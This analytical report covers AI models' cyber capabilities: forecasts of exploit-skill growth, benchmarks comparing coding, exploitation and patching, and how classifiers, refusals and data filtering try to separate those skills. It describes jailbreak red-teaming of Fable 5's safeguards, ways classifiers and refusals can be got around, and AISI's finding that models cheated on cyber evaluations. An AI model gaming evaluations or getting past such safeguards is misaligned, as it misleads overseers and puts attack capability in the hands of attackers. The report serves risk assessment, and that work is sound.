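AISI points out that its doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber is close to the 4.2 months for software. This similarity is weaker evidence of a shared skill than it seems. The software estimates range from 3.6-fold to 17-fold growth a year, depending on the starting date, so a cyber figure almost anywhere in that range would have matched one of them. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mostly because of the new tasks. Two skills can also grow at the same rate just because companies spend more on both every year.

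The cyber trends soon proved to be poor forecasts. AISI nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time within three months, and by May Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both the old and new trends. AISI had estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate and 39 at the slower one. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to determine an exact horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend, but neither problem is large enough to explain the forecast's error.

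The measurement was conservative, since AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. One unusual model didn't cause the earlier estimate to fail, since leaving out any single model from the data before Mythos Preview gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Epoch AI measured the size of the surprise differently, by combining about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, into an index like its general one. It adjusted the scores for tasks that no model could pass. For example, ExploitGym's developers had told Epoch that only 60% to 70% of their vulnerabilities probably allow code execution, so Epoch treated 65% as a full score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to 13 months).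 On that trend, a model as good would have been expected in about November 2026, not April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five months).

The software trend changed less. AISI calculated from METR's data that adding Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. The model may have been further ahead than this suggests, because a single new model always moves a fitted line by less than its distance from the line, and METR had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. But on the available figures, it is well above the cyber trend and only slightly above the software one, as one would expect if exploits depend on long chains of steps.

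Other units give more extreme results. Cheng and colleagues measured how much simulated money Anthropic's models could take from vulnerable smart contracts, and found that the total had doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year, which is impossible with a fixed set of 12 contracts. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit every contract.

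AISI had not published a newer cyber doubling time by late October 2026. In July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could have inflated some scores. It is now building harder tests with active defenders. Until those tests produce results, nobody can say whether spring 2026 was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

### When a coding score warns too late

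A large rise on a hard coding test is a good reason to run exploit tests immediately, before employees start using the model widely. Skipping exploit tests because coding scores had barely moved would have been a bad mistake in early 2026. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in six months. Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 80.8%, about the same as the best models before it, and almost never produced a working exploit. Anthropic wrote in March that the model was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In April, Mythos Preview raised both the coding and exploit scores, and the public learned of both increases on the same day.

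So the coding score gave outsiders no advance warning of exploit skill. Anthropic could have had some warning, because a developer can test unfinished versions of a model during training. But it would have learned more by running exploit tests on those versions than by inferring exploit skill from their coding scores.

Partial progress on exploits would probably have been a better warning. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for intermediate steps, Cheng and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 was the first of the models they tested to gain any control of memory inside the browser engine's sandbox, although it never achieved code execution. Coding benchmarks can't show this kind of progress. But ExploitBench came out in May, a month after Mythos Preview, which was too late to give that warning.

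The time between a warning and wide access to the capability is also shrinking. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards. Their cyber skills matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, while the gap through most of 2025 was six to ten months. The gap may be longer for exploits, since Kimi K3 still couldn't achieve code execution on ExploitBench three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders who wait for open models' coding scores to catch up could lose most of this lead time.

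## How training and safeguards can separate coding skill from exploit skill

A company that wants to sell a good coding model without also selling an attack tool can either try to keep exploit skill out of the model during training, or leave the skill in and stop customers from using it. AI companies tried both in 2026. The two approaches can produce the same low score on an exploit test, so readers can't tell from the score alone which one a company used.

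### Inability, refusal and blocking

Suppose someone asks three models to write an exploit for the invented file server, and none of them delivers one. The first tries but lacks the skill to work out how to reach the payroll. The second has the skill but declines because it was trained to refuse such requests. The third also has the skill and starts writing, but a classifier cuts off its answer.

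These limits can be overcome in different ways. More attempts or a better harness can sometimes make up for a lack of skill, but usually a developer has to train a better model. A refusal may depend on how the user words the request, and anyone who holds the model's weights can try to train the model to stop refusing. A classifier stops blocking requests when the company switches it off for an approved customer or when a user finds a way around it.

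Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives scores with and without blocking by classifiers, which check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. By default, the classifiers block work that is almost always harmful, such as writing a computer worm, and "high risk dual use" work, such as developing exploits. They allow work that is usually harmless, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

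| Test | Opus 4.7, classifiers off | Opus 4.7, on | Opus 4.8, classifiers off | Opus 4.8, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 73.1% | 7.1% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 35.2% | 0% | 68.8% | 0% |
| Firefox 147, working exploit | 1.2% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 scores higher than the other model on both tests with the classifiers off, but lower on CyberGym with them on. The 1.0% score is relevant to a buyer who needs crash-triggering inputs from the standard product, and the 78.8% score is relevant to a risk assessor.

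The blocks are less complete on Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, where the model searches for flaws without a description of them. Opus 4.8 reached the second-lowest of the five grades on 18.1% of targets with the classifiers off and on 4.9% with them on. The classifiers may take longer to detect an attack in this test because it begins with a search for flaws, which they are supposed to allow.

The model can still refuse tasks when the classifiers are off. Anthropic generally tests the finished model, which keeps any tendency to refuse that it learned in training, so even the higher scores may understate what it can do. Testers can measure its full ability more closely by using a "helpful-only" version, which exists during training and has no safeguards, and by checking the logs for refusals.

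### Claude Opus 4.7 and the attempt to hold cyber skill down

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, about a week after announcing Mythos Preview. The launch tested the new safeguards on a less dangerous model. Anthropic also said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it tried to lower them without lowering other skills. The announcement didn't describe the method.

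| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| CyberGym | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| ExploitGym, successes out of 898 | 15 | 7 |
| Firefox 147, partial control | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| Firefox 147, working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% |

*Anthropic Opus 4.7*, from gentic.news, reports the new coding scores, and thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* summarises the Firefox results. The Decoder reported that Anthropic "deliberately throttles" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities. Anthropic did try to limit them, but it is less clear from the scores whether it succeeded.

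The fall on CyberGym means nothing by itself. It amounts to about 11 of 1,507 tasks, and two runs of equally good models would often differ by more than that. The harness matters far more, as Anthropic first reported 66.6% for Opus 4.6, then raised the figure to 73.8% after changing the harness settings to draw out more of the model's skill. Comparing Opus 4.7 with the old figure would have shown a gain of 6.5 points instead of a fall. The new figure is the fairer comparison because Anthropic adjusted it to match the way it tested Opus 4.7.

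The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview can be used to estimate roughly what Opus 4.7 would have scored on CyberGym if Anthropic hadn't tried to reduce its cyber skill. In that jump, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 3.1-fold on SWE-bench Pro and, using Opus 4.6's corrected score, 1.75-fold on CyberGym, which is about the square root of 3.1. Opus 4.7's odds on SWE-bench Pro rose 1.57-fold, so by the same rule its odds on CyberGym should have risen 1.25-fold, to a score of about 78%, five points higher than it got. This is a weak estimate, because the rule comes from one unusually strong model, which Anthropic may have tested with different settings.

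Refusals probably don't explain the shortfall. The 73.1% comes from a run without the classifiers, and Opus 4.7 was generally more willing than Opus 4.6 to take a user's stated purpose at face value, according to thezvi. It also refused only 0.28% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. A lack of persistence is a more plausible explanation, since in the ExploitGym logs Opus 4.7 often stopped after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. But on ExploitBench, when the harness prompted the model to keep going, its average rose only from 3.46 to 3.66 capabilities out of 16.

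The Firefox test complicates the case for a reduction. Opus 4.7 gained partial control about twice as often as Opus 4.6, although it produced only about three working exploits in 250 attempts, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Some of the increase in partial control may be noise, because the Opus 4.8 card gives Opus 4.7 a lower score of 35.2% for partial control or better, though this is still well above Opus 4.6's score.

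The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.7 on an attack against a simulated company network. The model didn't complete the attack and got through fewer steps than Opus 4.6, which hadn't completed it either. On its best attempt, Opus 4.7 finished work that would take a human expert about five hours. The institute called its results a lower bound and said the model might succeed with more tokens or more attempts.

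These results suggest that Anthropic slowed the growth of cyber skill while coding improved. They don't show that it removed any cyber skill the earlier model had, and even the slowdown is uncertain. Anthropic could find out by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether it tried to reduce cyber skill, then giving both the same tests.

The cyber chapter of the Opus 4.8 card doesn't mention a second attempt. Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7 and was better at most exploit tests. It averaged 5.02 capabilities on ExploitBench and produced working Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts. OSS-Fuzz was an exception, as Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three targets and Opus 4.8 reached it on none.

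### Leaving out cyber training

Anthropic took a milder approach with Claude Opus 5 in July. The model's *System Card* (2026) says that Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. Omitting such tasks differs from trying to suppress a skill, because the model can still acquire it from other training.

It evidently did. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, all with the classifiers off.

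| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a basic crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top grade | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, runs with code execution | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

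Opus 5 almost matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but is much worse at turning them into exploits. Anthropic considers Opus 5 comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many general coding tests and ahead on some. A buyer could therefore get much the same coding skill with less exploit skill, the kind of separation Anthropic had tried to achieve with Opus 4.7.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the weaker cyber skill partly to the training that Anthropic avoided. That may be right, but Opus 5 also costs half as much as Fable 5 and is probably a smaller model, and exploits may simply benefit more from size. Mythos Preview is a reason to doubt that training choices explain most of the gap. Anthropic said it hadn't explicitly trained that model for exploitation either, yet Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 70.8% of its Firefox attempts, more than Opus 5 did.

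The comparison with Opus 4.8 gives less reason to hope that developers can control exploit skill by leaving it out of training. In a single generation, the number of ExploitBench runs that ended in code execution rose from two of 410 (about 0.5%) to 99 of 410 (24%). If Anthropic's account of the training is right, general improvement was enough to produce this increase.

The omission also seems to have made little difference to attacks on whole networks. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed the range "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts. On "Doing Life", a similar range with basic defences such as antivirus software, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. However, it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. It did not complete "Cooling Tower",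 the industrial range.

The institute builds these networks around common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. An agent can make much of its progress by exploring patiently and keeping track of what it has found, as it would in a long programming task. Leaving exploit writing out of the agent's training would do little to weaken those abilities.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with more cyber skill

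OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on both CyberGym (85.6% vs. 81.8%) and ExploitGym (39.5% vs. 25.95%). These gains could come from greater skill or from fewer refusals.

If both models have the same skill and GPT-5.5 loses points only by refusing, it would have to refuse about 4% of the tasks that GPT-5.5-Cyber solves on CyberGym (1 − 81.8/85.6) and 34% of those that GPT-5.5-Cyber solves on ExploitGym (1 − 25.95/39.5). Refusals could follow this pattern, since a request for a working exploit looks more dangerous than a request for an input that causes a crash. Refusals alone could therefore explain the differences in scores.

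Results from the next generation of models give some reason to think that training mattered more. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's refusal test, yet OpenAI reported 30.3% for it on ExploitGym. A model that refuses nearly all such requests in ordinary use can therefore still do well on an exploit benchmark, perhaps because the testers use a version that refuses less or because the task makes clear that the work is authorised. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in the same way, refusals probably explain only a small part of the 13.55-point gap on ExploitGym. Counting the refusals in both models' logs would give much better evidence.

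CyberGym and ExploitGym can't show whether the specialised model also became better or worse at ordinary programming. Shibaev and colleagues found that tuning models on one kind of coding task made them worse at others, though varied training examples may prevent this.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small security model that a team at Cisco built from Meta's open Llama 3.1. The team trained Llama further on 8 billion tokens of security text, then on about two million worked examples, of which just over a quarter concerned security and about a third mathematics or coding. After a final round of training on tasks with checkable answers, the model did about as well as Meta's own version on most of six general tests, one of which consists of short programming problems.

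The model scored 75.3% on a test of matching known vulnerabilities to the type of mistake behind them, higher than the 18 other models in the comparison. Security training therefore doesn't have to reduce general ability. But these security tests mostly cover facts and classifications, and none requires a working exploit, so they are weak evidence of whether the same is true of a model like GPT-5.5-Cyber.

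### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model with two settings

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the cleanest example of separating coding skill from exploit skill, because they have the same weights and price per token and differ only in their safeguards. The Mythos 5 exploit scores therefore measure a skill that Fable 5 also has but that its safeguards are meant to keep from users.

Opus 4.8, a weaker model, takes over Fable 5's cyber requests, and the user gets a notice when this happens. The classifiers cover exploits and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to another. At launch they also covered the search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Fable 5 with these requests blocked outright, and the model made no progress on any of the tests. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests.

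Anthropic also looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours searching for a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, and found none. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model did not comply with any of them. The UK institute had only a short time with the system but made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thinks preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

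A successful jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore be much more dangerous than one of Opus 4.7. It could give an attacker the skill with which Mythos 5 produced working exploits in 88.4% of its Firefox attempts. Opus 4.7 produced them in 1.2% of its attempts, with no classifiers to get past.

The safeguards disrupt ordinary programmers' work only modestly. Fewer than 5% of sessions trigger them, and that figure includes requests about biology and chemistry and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities, so the share caused by cyber requests must be smaller. But the figure is an average over all customers, and a team that writes login systems or repairs vulnerabilities would trigger the classifiers far more often than a team that designs web pages. Anthropic admitted at launch that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

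Anthropic's Opus 5 has nearly the same cyber classifiers as Fable 5, but every customer can use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, because Anthropic wanted its coding customers to be able to find their own mistakes. The classifiers still block searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, a practice Anthropic considers more common in attacks.

The classifiers also work in two stages. A quick check screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. To measure the effect on defenders, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's.

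The distinction between source code and compiled programs protects closed-source software better than open-source software, because an outside attacker usually has only the compiled version of a closed-source program. But anyone can read the source code of Linux, Firefox or curl, so an attacker can ask Opus 5 to look for flaws in it as easily as a maintainer can. Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, so open-source software is protected mainly by the blocks on exploit writing.

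Anthropic has since extended the stricter approach to its cheaper models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model to launch with protections comparable to those of Fable 5.1. These protections cover cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model's abilities.

### Open-weight models and filtered training data

A company that publishes a model's weights can't rely on classifiers or refusals, because users can run the model without the classifiers and train away the refusals. Protection would last only if the model lacked exploit skill and that skill were hard to add.

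*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the company Reflection, describes an attempt to use training data to separate coding skill from exploit skill. Beam is a large open-weight model for coding and agentic work. Reflection says it excluded exploit collections, malware source code and practical attack instructions from the data. It also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests.

It is unclear how thorough the exclusion was. For the first and largest stage of training, the report lists filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but none for attack material. It says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. Beam may therefore have been trained on a good deal of material about exploits before the exclusion had any effect.

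Reflection tested Beam on 50 private hacking challenges from the security company Irregular. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the medium ones, and the second-highest number of hard ones. It failed the only expert challenge. Overall, it beat every Western open-weight model in the comparison but trailed the leading open models, the best two of which solved 31 challenges.

Whatever Reflection filtered out, Beam kept enough skill to lead the Western open models. This fits the Opus 5 result, where general training was enough to produce exploit skill. Reflection didn't train an unfiltered version for comparison, so we can't tell how much difference the filtering made. Beam's score might also understate its skill, because the harness wasn't tuned for security work and the model's refusal training was still in place. In a separate test, Beam declined or safely redirected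 88.9% of harmful cyber requests.

Meta's Code World Model is a small open-weight model specialised in writing and reasoning about code. Meta considers it competitive with larger models at repairing software. If coding skill carried over directly to hacking, it should also compete with them at hacking. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares it with three larger open models, giving each model ten attempts at every task.

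| Model | Cybench, out of 40 | Hack The Box, average share of steps | Exploits for compiled programs, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 10 | 41.0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10 | 53.7% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 41.9% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 54.2% | 1 |

Meta tested the models on ten machines from Hack The Box, a site where people practise breaking into virtual machines. None of the models took over any of the machines, even though the testers supplied the result of each step a model failed. Llama 4 Maverick, a general-purpose model, completed the largest share of steps on average, ahead of the two specialised coding models, which suggests that training a model for coding doesn't automatically make it good at hacking.

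The evidence is weak, though, because all four models scored near the bottom of the scale. The difference between one success and two out of 12 could be chance, and a coding specialist might do better than other models only once models are good enough to finish an exploit. Meta also noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a challenge without attempting it. These "soft refusals" may have lowered some scores, especially those of gpt-oss-120b.

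Meta didn't test retraining the model for attacks. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to test retraining in future. That assumption is hard to rely on, because others have already turned open coding models into security models. For example, the makers of DeepHat, a model that Yang and colleagues compared with their own, started from the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

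DeepHat and the Cisco model show that outsiders can add security knowledge to a small open model. They don't show that a skill returns after a developer has removed it, since nobody had tried to remove security knowledge from the models they started from. The Beam and Code World Model tests don't show whether outsiders could add advanced exploit skill as easily as security knowledge. A developer who relies on filtered data could find out by retraining its own model on attack material before release and repeating the exploit tests.

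## Whether models that exploit flaws well also fix them and write secure code

Models that are better at exploiting flaws would worry defenders less if they were equally good at fixing them, because defenders could use the same models to fix their software before attackers exploit it. But the two skills are hard to compare, because a grader can confirm an exploit much more easily than a fix.

### Why a fix is harder to grade

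Patches are harder to check than exploits. An exploit that steals a file has clearly worked, but a patch that stops the grader's attack may still leave another route open or break the server.

CWE-bench, the repair benchmark by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, therefore runs two checks on every patch and multiplies the results:

R = S × F

S is 1 if the patch blocks every exploit written for the task, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the patched software still passes the tests of its normal functions, and 0 otherwise. The agent earns credit only if both are 1.

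Suppose the file server lacks the same check in the code that downloads files and the code that previews them, so an attacker needs only one of the two to reach the payroll. One agent adds the check to the download code but misses the preview code. Downloads and previews still work, so F = 1, but an exploit can still reach the payroll through a preview, so S = 0 and R = 0 × 1 = 0. A second agent switches off both features. No exploit works any more, so S = 1, but the server no longer shares files, so F = 0 and R is again 0.

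The gap between exploit and repair scores grows with the number of places that need the same check. Suppose the check is missing in five places, and a model has an 80% chance of exploiting any one of them and an 80% chance of repairing it. If the chances are independent, the model exploits at least one place 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.2^5) but repairs all five only 33% of the time (0.8^5). Real chances aren't independent, because a model that recognises the mistake once can look for it elsewhere. Even so, a repair score well below an exploit score doesn't by itself show that a model is worse at repair.

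### Eleven agents on CWE-bench

The November 2026 version of CWE-bench has 250 tasks in eight programming languages. For each task, the researchers inserted new vulnerabilities into a real open-source project. The agent gets the code and a description of the system and the threats it faces, and has an hour to find and repair the vulnerabilities. It has no internet access and isn't told the vulnerabilities' type, location or number.

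The table shows the five best and the weakest of the 11 agents. The last column is the cost per attempt divided by the single-attempt success rate.

| Model | Single attempt | At least once in four | Cost per attempt | Cost per successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 | $2.76 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 | $4.13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 | $5.69 |
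| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 | $6.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 | $1.38 |

GPT-6 Astra leads the exploit tests but comes fourth on this repair benchmark. The top four models are within three points of one another, and the error ranges on the researchers' statistical estimates of their ability all overlap. This is weak evidence that Astra is worse at repair than the other three, but fairly good evidence that its large lead in exploitation doesn't carry over to repair. Astra led in three of the benchmark's ten classes of weakness, including cryptography and secrets, where it repaired 79.5% of the flaws. On authentication and login sessions, the best agent repaired only 59.8%.

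Four attempts with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.16 and produce at least one correct repair on 73.6% of the tasks, while a single attempt with Opus 5.5 costs $1.85 and succeeds on 67.1%. But a defender doesn't have the benchmark's grader to tell which repair is correct. Unless they have another good way to check patches, cheap attempts are worth less to them than to an attacker.

The numbers aren't comparable with those from the benchmark's first version, which had 100 tasks. When Collinear AI launched that version in September, Claude Fable 5 led with 47%.

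### How far refusals explain Astra's place

CWE-bench counts a refused request as a failure, and the researchers don't break the failures down by cause. Even a small share of refusals could change the ranking. If safeguards had stopped 4.3% of Astra's attempts, and those tasks were of average difficulty, its success rate on the rest would be 64.2/0.957, or 67.1%, the same as the leader's.

Astra's results were more consistent across attempts than Opus 5.5's, and refusals could be one reason. Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, more than any other agent, had mixed results on 44, and failed all four on 68. Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks and failed all four attempts on 52. A classifier that blocks the same tasks every time could produce this consistency, but so could a model that either knows how to do a task or doesn't. The researchers have published all the runs on the 100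 public tasks, so anyone can count the refusals in 400 of Astra's 1,000 attempts.

*CyberBench* (2026), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, shows how much safeguards can affect scores. It has 60 tasks in which the agent must make a program crash and 56 in which it must patch a known crash. Opus 5.5 scored 74.6% with access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and 55.4% without it. Astra scored 41.1%, compared with 78.0% for GPT-6 Sol, and spent about four minutes on each task, a third as long as Sol.

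If the overall score is a plain average of the two halves, Astra could have scored 41.1% by solving 46 of the 56 patch tasks and none of the crash tasks. Other combinations would give the same average, but this one fits the short running time and OpenAI's decision to make the launch version of Astra refuse to create proofs of concept. The safeguards would then have blocked the crash tasks and had little effect on the patch tasks. CWE-bench tests only repair, so refusals probably lowered Astra's score much less there, though 4.3% is a small enough share that they could still account for its deficit.

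Kimi K3 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench, but it scored 75.2% on CyberBench, about one point less than GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 can evidently trigger crashes and repair them almost as well as Sol, which is far better at exploitation.

### The earlier picture from BountyBench

In 2025, agents sold as coding products looked much better at patching flaws than at exploiting them. On BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues found that Codex patched 90% of the flaws with either o3 or o4-mini, but exploited 47.5% with o3 and 32.5% with o4-mini. Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%.

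The harness seems to explain much of this. The researchers also ran five models in a plain harness that could only issue commands, and those agents patched 35% to 60% of the flaws and exploited 37.5% to 67.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in both Claude Code and the plain harness, though it used extended thinking in the plain one. It exploited 57.5% of the flaws in Claude Code and 67.5% in the plain harness, where it patched at most 60%. Tools designed for editing code apparently improved its repairs without helping its attacks.

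BountyBench's patch tasks were also easier than those on CWE-bench. The agent received a description of the flaw, whereas CWE-bench agents have to find the flaw before they can fix it, and the grader usually tried only one BountyBench exploit against the patch. In one task, any user of the web platform Lunary could delete another user's project. A successful patch added one condition to a single database command, requiring the project to belong to the user's own organisation. The fall from 90% on BountyBench to 67% on CWE-bench therefore doesn't mean that models have become worse at repair.

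### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of automated repair so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems built by seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. They searched real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%), up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and patched 43. The average cost was about $152 per competition task. DARPA describes its 68% patch rate as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found.

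The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, with patches for 11. CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition's records, raised the total to 25 flaws, of which the systems patched 12.

In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a patch only if it already had its own proof that the flaw existed. The organisers made the patch test harder in the final by testing each patch against every team's proofs, so a patch that stopped only the crash its own team had found could fail on another team's input.

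The final ranking is a weaker measure of repair skill than one might expect. Three of the seven systems suffered severe outages, and Team Atlanta won by nearly 80% partly because its system kept working throughout. Zhang, Park and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably used random-input testing and a simple repair agent, both ordinary techniques, would have finished in the top three.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

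The same researchers measured how often automatic checks accept a bad patch. They gave two general repair agents, one of them Claude Code, the planted flaws with working proofs and crash reports. A patch passed the checks if the program could be built, no longer crashed on the proof and still passed its functional tests. At least two experts then reviewed the patches that had passed. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%).

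Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program could loop endlessly, a common mistake was to stop it after a fixed number of rounds. Other patches blocked the route in the crash report but left the underlying flaw, as in the file-server example. A third group changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests didn't cover. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A few introduced new bugs, such as a memory leak.

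The better finalists made fewer mistakes. About 16% of Team Atlanta's submitted patches were wrong, as were 21% of those from the runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits. The more accurate teams checked their patches more before submission, by testing them against several proofs, running the patched program on new random inputs, or having a model criticise the patch. These agents used models from 2025, so agents with current models may make fewer mistakes. But the results are a reason to discount any repair score based on a single crashing input.

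Some repairs in the competition also went beyond the known attack. In shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, the organisers planted the same mistake at five places in one long function. Three systems fixed flaws there that they had no proof of, because some of them recognised the pattern and repaired every instance. For the earlier calculation, this means that such a system has to understand the mistake once instead of succeeding five separate times.

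### What became of the tools

All seven teams agreed to publish their systems. Han, Zhang and colleagues report that most of the published systems were largely unusable by anyone else because each depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists. They built OSS-CRS, a framework that runs parts from every finalist's system on ordinary machines. In April, Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation would adopt the framework.

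DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and had earned $830,000. The third-placed company, Theori, now sells its system under the name Xint. DARPA most wanted to reach operators of critical infrastructure, but they have been slow to adopt Xint, and Theori had signed fewer than five.

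FuzzingBrain, from the fourth-placed team, lists 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of them and patched 36, or 58% of the total, compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. The difference probably reflects maintainers' workload more than the quality of the findings, because 62 reports spread across 26 projects are far easier to handle than thousands.

### Spotting a flaw and exploiting it

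A defender has to notice a flaw before repairing it, and a model can be good at noticing flaws without being good at exploiting them. The security company Semgrep tests whether models can spot one kind of flaw, in which a program returns a record without checking that it belongs to the user who requested it. The flaw in Lunary was of this kind. Such flaws are hard to spot because the code is missing a check but contains nothing dangerous.

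Semgrep scores each model by its precision (the share of its reports that are real flaws) and its recall (the share of the real flaws that it reports), combined as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of flaws found, and it is low if either is low. In an August run, 82.6% of the reports from GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, were correct, but the model found only 16.0% of the flaws, so its F1 was 26.8%.

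GLM-5.2 became briefly famous for an earlier run. In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported that it had scored 39%, ahead of Claude Code at 28% or 37%, depending on the Claude model, and GPT-5.5 at 20%. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cited the result as a sign that advanced hacking abilities were becoming much cheaper.

Semgrep's test only requires the model to point at the flaw, so it doesn't measure exploitation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured exploitation with the US companies' classifiers switched off, and the models ranked in the opposite order.

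| Model | Spotting missing checks (Semgrep, June) | ExploitBench (CAISI) | PortBench, a coding test (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 21.4% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 38.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 40.7% | 78.0% |
| Mythos Preview | not tested | 57.2% | 80.1% |

PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark, tests how well models rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. It ranks the four models in the same order as ExploitBench. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but this coding test would have been a better guide to GLM-5.2's exploit skill than Semgrep's security test was.

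The difference between spotting and exploiting explains only part of the reversal. Semgrep tested for missing permission checks in web applications, while ExploitBench uses flaws in a browser engine, and the models in Semgrep's test ran in different harnesses. Semgrep also warned that its result came from a single run. In August, GLM-5.2 scored 26.8% on the same benchmark in Semgrep's follow-up on GLM-5.3 (2026), a fall of 12 points, which is more than its original lead over Claude.

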